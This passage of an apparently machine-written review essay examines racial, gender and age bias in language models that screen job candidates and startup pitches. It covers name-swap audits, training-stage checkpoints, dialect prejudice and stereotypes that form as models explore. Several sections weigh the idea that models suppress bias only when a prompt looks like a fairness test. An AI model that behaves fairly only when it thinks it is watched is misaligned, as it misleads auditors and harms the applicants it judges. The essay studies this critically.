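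An ordinary bonus for minority names, as in the reversal view, could also produce this pattern in the rankings. Suppose GPT scores five pitches of different quality at 9.0, 6.3, 6.2, 6.1 and 6.0, and adds 0.15 for a minority founder. The bonus lifts the weakest pitch from last place to fourth, but it raises the second-best only to 6.45, still far below the top pitch. The same bonus therefore makes the founder come last less often without producing more wins. This couldn't explain the result for pitches of equal quality, where the bonus should also produce extra wins.

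GPT might be copying people. Zhang found that investors favoured women and Asian founders among struggling startups. A model that had learned to do this would rank fewer of them last, but it should also have learned to mark them down among the most attractive startups, which would reduce their wins. Botelho and Wang report that wins did not increase, which could mean that they fell, as this explanation predicts, or that they stayed level.

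Another possibility is that identical pitches get similar scores simply because they are identical. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. The models tied all four every time when the applications differed only in a name signalling race, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal treatment of otherwise identical candidates therefore doesn't show that a model is suppressing a racial preference. Ties can't explain GPT's fewer last places, though, because GPT must have treated the names differently to produce that result.

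Vohra and Ravikiran also ran a disguised version, which tests the theory more directly. They mixed applications of different quality and balanced the races across many rankings, so that no single prompt looked like a test of bias. When they asked the models in an open question what such a request was for, only 2 percent of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. If the models had been hiding a racial bias whenever they recognised a test, it should have appeared here, but there was no significant racial difference. A larger run on hiring ruled out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places, or one place lost in every 19 rankings. The runs on lending and medical triage could rule out only larger penalties.

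Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, found contrary evidence. They gave models moral dilemmas that either stated a person's identity or only gave clues to it, keeping the identity itself the same. Giving only clues raised the rate of harmful decisions by 4.4 percentage points. The increase persisted when the models inferred the identity correctly, so misidentification wasn't the cause. The researchers call this performative compliance, meaning that models act less fairly as prompts look less like fairness tests.

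Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison but left the names visible, and a model may have learned to suppress bias when any name signals race. Shafiei and colleagues disguised identity, which is a closer test of the theory that visible identity triggers the suppression. But their result concerns moral dilemmas, not the ranking of candidates, and a prompt that requires more working-out could lead to worse decisions about anyone. The disguised rankings are more relevant to hiring and count against a large hidden racial penalty there, but the question is still open for pitches.

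Inequality could also persist without any hidden reaction to gender or race. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether and how much to invest in startups, while varying the founders' names and universities. Across 248,400 requests over 13 months, founders from elite universities received more investment in all 16 of the main model runs. The preference also held across industries. In a later test of six models on six pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 model-pitch combinations, and the three exceptions all came from one model.

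An elite degree is a conventional reason to back a founder, and it may predict success. But favoring elite degrees also benefits groups with better access to elite universities. A test that changes only the founder's name and keeps the university the same can't detect this effect. The effect is a clearer example of an unchanged "evaluative logic" than anything in the name experiments, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that the model has a hidden bias.

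Facchini's audit also suggests that the GPT results may not fully apply to other versions. Within a year, providers had retired two of the four models audited in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Replacement models also preferred elite universities, but to different degrees. A pattern as subtle as fewer last places might disappear with an update.

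### ChatGPT and masculine traits

A founder's style can influence a model as well as the founder's name. Li, Cao, Xu and Zhu tested this with ChatGPT in a series of experiments described in CUHK Business School's *Does AI perpetuate the boy’s club in startups?*

They first asked ChatGPT to describe successful entrepreneurs using a list of eight traits. Four were stereotypically masculine, such as dominance and aggressiveness, and four were stereotypically feminine, such as warmth and sensitivity. ChatGPT chose assertive, expressive and warm for both men and women, and of these only assertive is traditionally masculine.

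The researchers then had ChatGPT read a text that emphasised masculine traits, feminine traits, both or neither, before it judged a business proposal from a founder of unstated gender. ChatGPT did not undervalue feminine traits. When the researchers used real business ideas from Reddit, it gave higher marks to those written in a warmer and more collaborative style.

In the last experiments, ChatGPT had to act like an investor, weigh personality traits along with detailed business ideas, and calculate an investment score. Its preference changed to assertive pitches that embraced risk. Li's explanation is that ChatGPT no longer "realises" that gender is involved and treats the task as a mathematical exercise.

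This resembles symbolic compliance, since the stereotype appears once the task stops looking like a question about gender. But the researchers changed several things at once, including the role, the calculation and the amount of business detail. The form of a question can affect a model's answers for many reasons. ChatGPT may also have treated willingness to take risks as relevant to venture capital, where investors rely on a few very large successes. To isolate the effect of the calculation, researchers would have to give ChatGPT the same role and pitches with and without a formula.

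Favouring masculine traits is also different from favouring men. Suppose the formula multiplies assertiveness by 0.3 and warmth by 0.1. A founder who scores 8 for assertiveness and 5 for warmth gets 2.9 points, while one who scores 5 for assertiveness and 8 for warmth gets 2.3. Changing the founders' names doesn't change either total. But if women more often pitch in the warmer style, they will score lower on average, and a name-swap test won't detect that gap.

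Human investors seem to do something similar. *Asking Better Questions* (2024) says they match founders' behaviour to patterns from past successes, and most of those patterns come from men. *Looks Matter* also found that the advantage of a masculine face did not depend on the founder's gender. A model with the same preference may have inherited it from people. If the model has to write out its formula, an investor can at least see how much weight it gives assertiveness and decide whether that weight is justified.

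## Does the bias come from training text, later training or the task itself?

Most audits, including the one by Gao and colleagues, test only finished models, so they can't show at which stage of training a preference appeared. A more direct method is to take a saved copy of one model after each stage of training, known as a checkpoint, and give every checkpoint the same test. The four views predict different results:

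| View | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Favours white and male candidates | Still favours them, perhaps less |
| Reversal, with post-training as the cause | Favours white and male candidates | Favours Black and female candidates |
| Occupation | Favours men in men's jobs and women in women's jobs | Much the same pattern |
| Symbolic compliance | Marks down the same groups in open and disguised tests | The gap shrinks in open tests but not in disguised ones |

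If a base model shows no gap, it may be unbiased, or it may not be following the instructions at all.

The bias could also come from the task. A model that repeatedly chooses candidates and receives feedback on how they performed might develop a bias it didn't have at the start, regardless of its training.

### Stories about workers at four stages of training

Few developers release their checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI releases them for its OLMo 3 models, along with the training data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested the version with 7 billion parameters after each of four stages:

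1. Pretraining produces the base model.
2. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate about 2.1 million example answers.
3. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, and makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sets tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and rewards correct answers.

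The researchers had each checkpoint write short life stories about workers in 15 occupations, from carpenter to secretary. In 9,600 stories the prompt stated the worker's gender, and in another 9,600 the model had to choose it. A second language model labelled the gender of each main character. When the prompt had stated the gender, the label matched it 90.5 percent of the time.

When the character's gender was left open, the later checkpoints wrote about women more often than the base model did. The researchers report this difference as an odds ratio, which is the later checkpoint's odds of writing a female character divided by the base model's. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1.

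| Checkpoint | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Share of women if the base model's share were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

An odds ratio of 3.14 raises women's share from 50 percent to 76 percent, or from 10 percent to 26 percent, so it doesn't mean women become 3.14 times as common.

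The evidence for a shift in the odds between the base model and fine-tuning is much stronger than the evidence that the last two stages added to it. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the odds rose with every stage. The estimates do rise, but their intervals overlap heavily, and each one compares a checkpoint with the base model rather than with the previous checkpoint.

Some of that first shift could come from the prompts' different wording, because the base model got the opening of a story to continue, while the later checkpoints got an instruction to write one. The three later checkpoints shared a prompt, so comparisons among them are cleaner, but the differences among them are the smallest.

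The occupational stereotypes persisted at every stage. In the pooled results, the odds of being a woman were over a thousand times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter. In the earlier formula for the occupation view, post-training changed *a*, the general preference, but left *b*, the stereotyping, large. But the statistical model assumes that differences between occupations are the same at every stage, so it can't show whether *b* grew or shrank somewhat.

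This is roughly what the occupation view predicts. It fits poorly with an inherited preference for men, because the base model already gave women more than their real share of jobs in nearly all of 84 occupations.

Gadhia and colleagues searched the fine-tuning examples for the cause of the shift. The examples contained about 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2.24 million male ones, a surplus of 7.7 percent. A model that copied this ratio would choose a woman with odds of about 1.08 to 1, far too close to even to explain the result. Most of the workers in the examples were men, which should have pushed the model toward choosing men.

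But counting words doesn't show how the examples affect a model. A few thousand answers with objections to stereotypes might influence it more than millions of ordinary pronouns. Testing this would mean retraining the model without those answers, which the researchers didn't do.

When the prompt stated the gender, stories about men became much more varied in content at every stage of post-training. Stories about women became slightly more varied after fine-tuning, but after the last two stages they were not significantly more varied than the base model's. This could matter if an employer has a model summarise candidates before rating them, since the summaries of women might be more alike.

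### From the pretraining text to an earlier model

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, also examined the pretraining text. They searched the training corpus of OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the same institute, for sentences that mentioned one of 220 occupations and a gendered word. Female words were in the majority for only 28 of the occupations. They then generated more than 3 million texts about the same occupations.

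Women appeared even less often in the base model's output than in its training text. After fine-tuning, the gender balance was closer to that of the real workforce. After preference training, the model over-represented women in most occupations.

The researchers measured stereotyping by how far each occupation was from an even split between men and women. A score of 0.35 means 35 percentage points away from even, such as 85 percent men and 15 percent women.

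| Sector | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Cleaning | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average over all occupations | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The average improved, but cleaning and healthcare support went from almost even to lopsided. This happens when a general shift towards women leaves the stereotypes in place.

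Thaler and colleagues offer a likely but untested explanation for how this could happen even if the examples are mostly about men. In the preference data, male words outnumbered female ones in both the accepted and the rejected answers, but the imbalance was larger in the rejected answers (20.4 percent, compared with 12.8 percent in the accepted ones). Preference training pushes a model away from whatever distinguishes the rejected answers, which here included a stronger male skew.

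The two base models also erred in opposite directions, with the earlier one writing about too few women and OLMo 3 about too many. Both the pretraining text and the prompts had changed between them. The OLMo 3 prompt listed gender among the details to fill in, which may have made the model more likely to write about a woman. Either way, results from a single base model can't show what pretraining does in general.

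Other measures also suggest that post-training leaves much of the earlier pattern in place. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise in models' responses to prompts that named a demographic group and an occupation. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, generally raised the scores but left the groups in much the same order.

Benchmark scores need more caution. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed a small Pythia model on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that pairs stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones. The gender score was 0.578 before any training and 0.575 after 512 steps, so such a score can't be read as a measure of what the model has absorbed.

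### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

A model that portrays more carpenters as women won't necessarily select more women for carpentry jobs. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested hiring decisions directly, including at four checkpoints of a larger OLMo 3 model with 32 billion parameters.

Each model was given a vacancy and two short profiles, each with a name, job title, degree, college, graduation year and skills, and asked whom to interview. One candidate's name and graduation year were changed to signal race, gender and age. Each model made 121,600 decisions across 76 occupations. Each candidate was listed first half the time to cancel out position effects.

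The table shows how many percentage points more often the model picked candidates from each group. A positive figure means the model favoured the group at the top of the column, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Checkpoint | Black rather than white | Women rather than men | Older rather than younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +2.0* | +2.6* | −5.1* |
| After fine-tuning | −0.4 | +2.6* | −10.1* |
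| After preference training | −0.2 | +2.3* | −9.4* |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.1 | +2.4* | −9.3* |

None of the explanations fits all three columns. The preference for women existed before post-training and hardly changed during it. The preference for Black candidates disappeared during fine-tuning, so post-training removed that preference rather than creating it. The penalty for older candidates doubled in the same stage, so post-training can strengthen one bias while removing another.

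The results also differ from those for the stories, in which the smaller OLMo 3 model's preference for women grew after fine-tuning. The model size, prompts and task all differed, so the comparison can't isolate the reason. But it shows that a change in how often a model writes about women doesn't reliably predict whom it will pick for a job.

Bone and colleagues also compared ten models from different developers before and after post-training. On average, post-training moved the results 1.5 points towards Black candidates, 1.1 points towards women and 3.6 points against older candidates. The bias against older candidates grew in eight of the ten models. The shift on race came almost entirely from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their base versions picked Black candidates about 7 points less often than white candidates, and post-training removed nearly all of that gap.

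Those two models look like the best evidence that models inherit bias from training text and later training corrects it. But their base versions almost ignored the candidates' qualifications, and all the models had to answer by writing the chosen person's name, so the base versions may simply have written the more familiar name. Among younger candidates, Granite's base version picked Black women about 12 points less often than white women, but Black men only about 2 points less often than white men. Name familiarity could explain this difference, because the Black women's names included Lakeisha and Tawanda, which are probably among the rarest on the list.

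### Does post-training amplify the bias?

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had models choose between two résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, across 177 occupations. (This is Michael Thaler, not the Marion Thaler who led the study of the earlier OLMo model.) They compared ten base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396 percent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 percent and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 percent.

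These increases are large partly because the base models' preferences were tiny. A woman's odds of selection were about 3 percent higher than an otherwise identical man's before post-training and about 13 percent higher afterwards.

Qualifications also came to matter much more. The base models chose almost at random, and post-training increased the weight on every qualification by 235 to 352 percent. Dividing each group's effect by the effect of one year of education shows how the preferences changed relative to merit:

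| Group | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Worth 1.2 extra years of education | Worth 1.3 extra years |
| Black candidates | Worth 0.9 extra years | Worth 1.0 extra year |
| Disabled candidates | Cost 1.6 years | Cost 0.9 years |

The figures for the base models are imprecise, but comparing against years of work experience instead gives the same pattern. Relative to qualifications, the preferences for women and Black candidates barely changed after post-training, and the disability penalty fell. Post-training seems to have strengthened a preference the models already had by making them respond more strongly to everything in the résumé.

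Both descriptions are true. The finished model ranks applicants, so the larger gap is the one that affects them. But the experiment is stronger evidence that the preference began in pretraining than the paper's title suggests.

The researchers also changed one label on a résumé, such as the candidate's race, and measured how far the change moved the models' internal numbers towards choosing that candidate. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, post-training strengthened the push towards women and Black candidates in the later layers of the network, and produced a slight push away from disabled ones. Bone and colleagues found that the same model lost its preference for Black names during post-training. The findings may conflict because a stated race and a name have different effects.

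Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for a possible cause in 110,295 safety examples from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. About 5.8 percent mentioned gender, 5.1 percent race and 4.6 percent disability. Examples with arguments for a group's equal standing were 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender, and 40 percent rarer than for race. The groups fared in the same order, but three groups are too few to establish a cause. The convincing test would be to change the examples and retrain the model, as in the pronoun experiments on pretraining text.

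The evidence on hiring still has gaps because Bone and colleagues traced only one model through every training stage, using brief profiles and a forced choice. An audit could show whether their result holds in a setting closer to Gao and colleagues' test by giving full résumés to every checkpoint of several models and asking for a yes or no on each résumé.

Post-training may also affect applicants by making models agree more often. Bone and colleagues counted how often at least nine of their ten models usually rejected the same candidate. If each decision had been a coin toss, this would have happened about 1 percent of the time. It happened 5.6 percent of the time with the base versions and 17.3 percent with the post-trained versions. Much of the agreement probably reflects better judgement of qualifications. But the post-trained rate was 20.1 percent for older candidates and 14.5 percent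 for younger ones, so an older applicant has less chance of finding an employer whose model disagrees.

### Stereotypes that models form on the job

A model can also develop a bias against a group it has never read about. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) from Princeton and the University of Chicago had models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player recruits for a fictional city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each group applies for a job. The player hires one of them and learns whether the hire succeeded.

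Every candidate had a 90 percent chance of success at every job, but the player didn't know this. The jobs fell into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers measured how far each group ended up in particular types of job:

stratification index = 2 − average of (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*)

Here *p* is the share of a group's jobs that are of a given type, the sum runs over the four types, and the average is over the groups. The index is 0 if each group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types, 1 if they are split equally between two types, and 2 if each group gets only one type.

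| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because 40 hires are too few to spread perfectly evenly.

The mechanism starts with an early success. Suppose the player happens to choose a Tufa for the first doctor's job and the hire succeeds. For the next doctor's job, the player has one success for the Tufa and no information about the other groups, so it picks a Tufa again and adds only to the Tufa record. If a Weki gets a chance and fails, which happens one time in ten, the player may never try another, leaving the group's recorded success rate at zero although its true rate is 90 percent.

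Researchers call this a trade-off between exploring (trying other options to learn about them) and exploiting (repeating what has worked). Bai, Fiske and Griffiths had already proposed this trade-off as a source of human stereotypes in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (2022). Each choice is sensible given what the player knows, but the player ends up with a false overall picture.

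Any strategy in this game produces 36 successes in 40 rounds on average. A player does no worse by sticking with one group, so the goal of hiring successfully gives the model no reason to treat the groups equally. The index measures who got which jobs, so a model could score highly by repeating its earlier choices, without predicting that the other groups would do worse.

Which group ended up in which jobs usually varied from one game to the next, about as much as it did among people. If the invented names had carried associations from the training text, the same group should have ended up in the same jobs each time. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent when it answered without reasoning first, but the prompt always listed the groups in the same order, so a position effect might explain some of that consistency.

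Nothing the model had read about the groups favoured any of them, and neither did any real difference between them, so in that sense the bias arose without biased input. Training may still have produced the general tendency to repeat early successes. This tendency was stronger in newer and larger models, and Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times Claude 3 Haiku's. The researchers suggest that better models draw firmer conclusions from past results. In *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, Yildirim (2026) reports that the published version covered 15 models, and that o3 again had the most extreme result.

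Real applications contain more information than a group label, which may weaken the effect. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding relevant details (each person's age and education) lowered the index by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. A bonus for variety lowered the index more reliably than asking the models to be fair, and it brought almost all of them below the level of random choice. But the bonus directly rewarded the outcome that the index measures, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it could reduce successful hires if the groups did differ, for example in education.

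A hiring agent that keeps a record of past hires and uses it to choose the next ones could become biased by how those hires turned out. Two employers could start with the same model and end up with opposite biases because their first few hires went differently, and an audit before either began hiring would miss both. This mechanism can't explain the gaps in ordinary paired tests, where the model never learns how a hire turned out.

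## Do models react to names or to the way candidates write?

A name-swap test can miss bias that works through proxies such as dialect, hobbies or turns of phrase. The risk is greatest if post-training has taught models not to penalise a name like Lakisha, but has not done the same for these proxies. The test would then show no gap, or a gap in Lakisha's favour, even if the models marked down many Black applicants for the way they write.

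The reversal view holds that models have come to prefer Black candidates, so it predicts that they will do so however they learn a candidate's race. The symbolic compliance view holds that training has only covered up the most obvious signs of prejudice, so it predicts that the preference will disappear or change direction when the only clue to race is how a candidate writes.

### Prejudice against a dialect

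Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) first tested this with dialect in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They studied African American Vernacular English, which has its own consistent grammar. For example, "He be working" means he usually works, not that he is working now.

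The researchers took 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English, and asked models to describe the writer of each version, without mentioning race. For example, if a model gives the word "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the dialect version and 1 percent after the standard one, it associates the dialect with laziness. The researchers got similar results with unrelated tweets in the dialect and in standard American English.

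All twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, were less likely to match speakers of the dialect to jobs. They associated the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard.

The researchers also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The table shows how favourable the models' descriptions were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

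| What the model described | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named as a group | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| The writer of a text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The descriptions of African Americans became much more favourable, but those of dialect speakers barely changed. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they know to look for it, but that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

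They also write that models trained on human feedback show stronger hidden prejudice, but the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 wasn't statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the hidden prejudice stayed about the same. The comparison also involves only two models, which may have differed in other ways besides human feedback.

### Names and dialect in the same models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested how 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, respond to first names and to dialect. The models acted as annotators, labeling texts as they would for researchers or companies. In one experiment, they read short self-introductions that differed only in the first name and answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. In the other, they read 15 self-introductions, each with the same content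 in standard English and in dialect.

The table shows the average change in how often the models answered yes, in percentage points.

| Is the person or text... | Black name instead of white name | Dialect instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| From an educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional in tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable and people who wrote in dialect as less hireable. The dialect penalty was statistically significant in 14 of them. Llama 4 Maverick rated 81 percent of the standard introductions as hireable, but 54 percent of the dialect ones.

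Törnberg's explanation is that developers correct bias against names, and perhaps overcorrect it, because an auditor who finds a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily knows at once what is wrong. Bias against a dialect is harder to spot. Similarly, in the startup experiments, GPT resisted openly prejudiced comments more than bias phrased as business criticism. But Törnberg tested only finished models, so the role of training is a guess. The explanation also fits poorly with Bone and colleagues' hiring test, in which OLMo 3 preferred Black names before post-training and stopped preferring them during it.

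The exception for hireability is narrower than Törnberg's abstract implies. Arab names gained 7.6 points, and the gain was significant in 12 models. Asian names gained 3.0 points, and Hispanic names gained nothing. For Black names, no single model's preference was significant. All 19 models leaned the same way, but they were tested on the same names and texts, and eight came from OpenAI.

The name lists have problems too. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest older women, and the Arab names include Arlene and Rajesh. The introductions also deliberately left out anything relevant to the questions. In one, the person enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. Those details give a model no real basis for judging whether someone is hireable, and the name might have less effect if the introduction included a work history.

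The models also had not learned to ignore names in general, since the penalty for Black names on self-discipline was about twice as large as the bonus on hireability. If training did make the models more careful with names, the effect seems mostly limited to the hiring question.

The dialect penalty is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the estimate comes from 15 introductions, which the models read in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that showing models both dialects together can increase the bias. They had three models rate Hofmann and colleagues' paired tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the dialect versions worse on nearly every trait even when they saw each tweet alone. When DeepSeek-V3 saw the two versions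 together, the differences grew by an average of 52 percent.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But the two tests aren't equivalent, because Hofmann and colleagues' open test asked about African Americans as a group, while this one attached a dialect label to a tweet. A model may show less bias when asked about a race than when told which dialect a text is in. The label also reduced bias in some cases, such as when DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 rated tweets one at a time.

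Few people write a résumé in dialect, so these results matter most where software reads interview transcripts, chat messages or social media posts. They also show that the reversal view describes, at most, how models respond to names and labels, not how models treat Black people in general.

### The wording of the job advertisement

The employer's wording, rather than the candidate's, may trigger gender bias. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 40 job advertisements. Half used assertive, stereotypically masculine words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used cooperative words such as "supportive". Six small models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidate's profile stated only their gender and that they were exploring new opportunities.

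| Wording of the advertisement | Women's average score | Men's average score | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 6.72 | 6.85 | +0.13 |
| Cooperative | 7.53 | 7.11 | −0.42 |

Women scored about 0.8 points lower with the assertive advertisements than with the cooperative ones. The researchers measured this effect with the rank-biserial correlation. For two scores drawn at random, one from each kind of advertisement, it is

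*r* = P(cooperative score is higher) − P(assertive score is higher)

The effect size *r* is 0 if neither kind of advertisement tends to score higher, and 1 if every cooperative advertisement scores higher than every assertive one. For women, *r* was 0.309, which means the cooperative advertisement would score higher in about 65 percent of comparisons if ties were split evenly. For men, *r* was 0.118 and not statistically significant.

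Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that assertive wording penalises women and leaves men unaffected. But a significant drop for women and a non-significant one for men don't establish that the two drops differ. With assertive wording, women also scored only 0.13 points below men (last column of the table). Most of the contrast comes from the cooperative advertisements, where women scored 0.42 points above men. This pattern fits the occupation view combined with a slight overall preference for women.

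It is also unclear whether the models responded to the wording or to the job. The assertive advertisements had titles such as "Senior Sales Strategist", and the cooperative ones had titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator". When the researchers removed the titles, the drop for women was still 0.69 points, and when they showed only the titles, there was no significant effect. So the titles weren't responsible, but the descriptions were still for different kinds of work. Advertising the same job in both styles would be a cleaner test.

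A companion experiment on race kept the job title the same and changed the description. One version emphasised equal opportunity, and the other emphasised "cultural fit" and polish. Black candidates' scores fell from 8.45 to 6.25 when the wording changed, and white candidates' scores fell from 7.16 to 6.16. The researchers call this a penalty for candidates who aren't white, but on average Black candidates still scored slightly higher than white ones after the change, having lost most of their earlier advantage. Only Mistral rated the other groups below white candidates when the advertisement emphasised fit.

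The results may not apply to screening applicants. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. The profile was almost empty, so they had little information except gender. They were also matching jobs to a person, as a job board does when it recommends vacancies, and a model might do this by predicting which jobs women like. An employer's software assesses whether a person suits a job, and would normally have a full résumé.

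### When ChatGPT writes the résumé

A model can also put a gender difference into the résumé itself. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Each prompt gave an occupation and one of 32 names, half of them women's. The researchers matched the men's and women's names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested.

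ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. American census data show no such age gap across the workforce. But the researchers found such a gap in about 1.4 million online images and videos, and similar associations in language models trained on internet text, so ChatGPT may have learned it from online material.

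They then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, which adds up to 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

ChatGPT wrote each résumé separately, so the older men's résumés had different contents from the older women's, and the scoring results aren't from a paired test. According to Stanford's summary, older men did better even with the same initial information, which means the same kind of prompt, not the same résumé. The scores could reflect a preference for older men, differences between the résumés, or both.

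The differences in the writing are enough to cause harm. Even if an employer deletes the names from these résumés, the woman still has almost a year less experience than the man, so a fair reader would rank her lower. A real applicant would presumably correct her dates, so the risk is greatest for people who give a chatbot little information and accept what it writes.

### What remains after the name is gone

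Even an accurate résumé contains many clues to gender and race, and several weak clues together can be strong evidence. Suppose half of the applicants are women, and a résumé mentions three things that are each twice as common among women as among men. If the three are independent, the odds that the applicant is a woman are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. After the Bocconi researchers removed names and pronouns, their classifier identified gender 81 percent of the time, and it may have relied on many small differences of this kind.

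Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested which résumé details reveal a candidate's gender and ethnicity. They wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. They used the F1 score to measure how well models could identify the candidates' gender and ethnicity. The score is 1 when a model finds every member of each group and makes no false guesses.

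Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, scoring at least 0.97, compared with 0.13 without any of the added details. Languages did not help it identify gender, where its score stayed at 0.47. The gender score rose to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

The details also affected the models' decisions. Eighteen models compared each résumé with a copy that left out the personal details. The win rates of the best and worst of the eight groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Some difference would arise by chance with eight groups, but the models largely agreed on the order. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian candidates did worst.

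Tan and colleagues picked details that fit stereotypes, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so a typical résumé would reveal less. An employer could delete the hobbies and lose little useful information. Deleting the languages would hide most of the ethnic signal in these résumés, but it would also hide a translator's main qualification.

### Telling a proxy from a qualification

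The same difficulty affects most of the evidence on proxies. An employer hiring someone to write to clients has good reason to care how applicants write. Membership in a robotics club may suggest that an applicant has technical skills as well as that the applicant is male. A model that rewards these things might be responding to an applicant's fit for the job rather than to the group the applicant seems to belong to.

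Hofmann and colleagues answered part of this objection by testing Appalachian English and text with random errors. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard text adequately explained the stereotypes. Relevance is also a poor defence for some of Törnberg's results. A model might reasonably describe an introduction written in dialect as informal, but grammar is no basis for describing its writer as less intelligent.

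Tan and colleagues give two arguments that relevance to the job doesn't explain the models' preferences. The order of the groups was similar whether men, women or neither dominated the occupation. When only the language differed, the version with Chinese languages won most often in all four models they tested, although none of the advertisements required a language. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could help with customers and colleagues even if the advertisement doesn't mention it.

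A better experiment would give the model the relevant information directly. Suppose a model scores an applicant 80 when the interview transcript is in standard English and 60 when it is in dialect. The researcher then adds the same excellent result from a supervised writing test to both files, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. The model had apparently been using dialect as a proxy for writing skill, which explains 15 points of the gap but not the other 5. The researcher could check this by repeating the experiment for a warehouse job, where writing matters little and a penalty based on writing skill should be much smaller.

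This would show why the model marks the applicant down, but not whether its prediction about writing skill was right. To check the prediction, researchers would need to know how well people who speak the dialect in interviews later write at work. If they write as well as anyone else, the 15-point deduction is also a mistake, and it mainly affects Black applicants.

In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, wording had a more consistent effect than names. Masculine descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, even when the name, title and pronouns stayed the same. In the four combinations where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the total gap. A test that changed only those would have missed much of the gap. But descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people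 manager" can refer to different jobs, so some of the wording effect may be legitimate.

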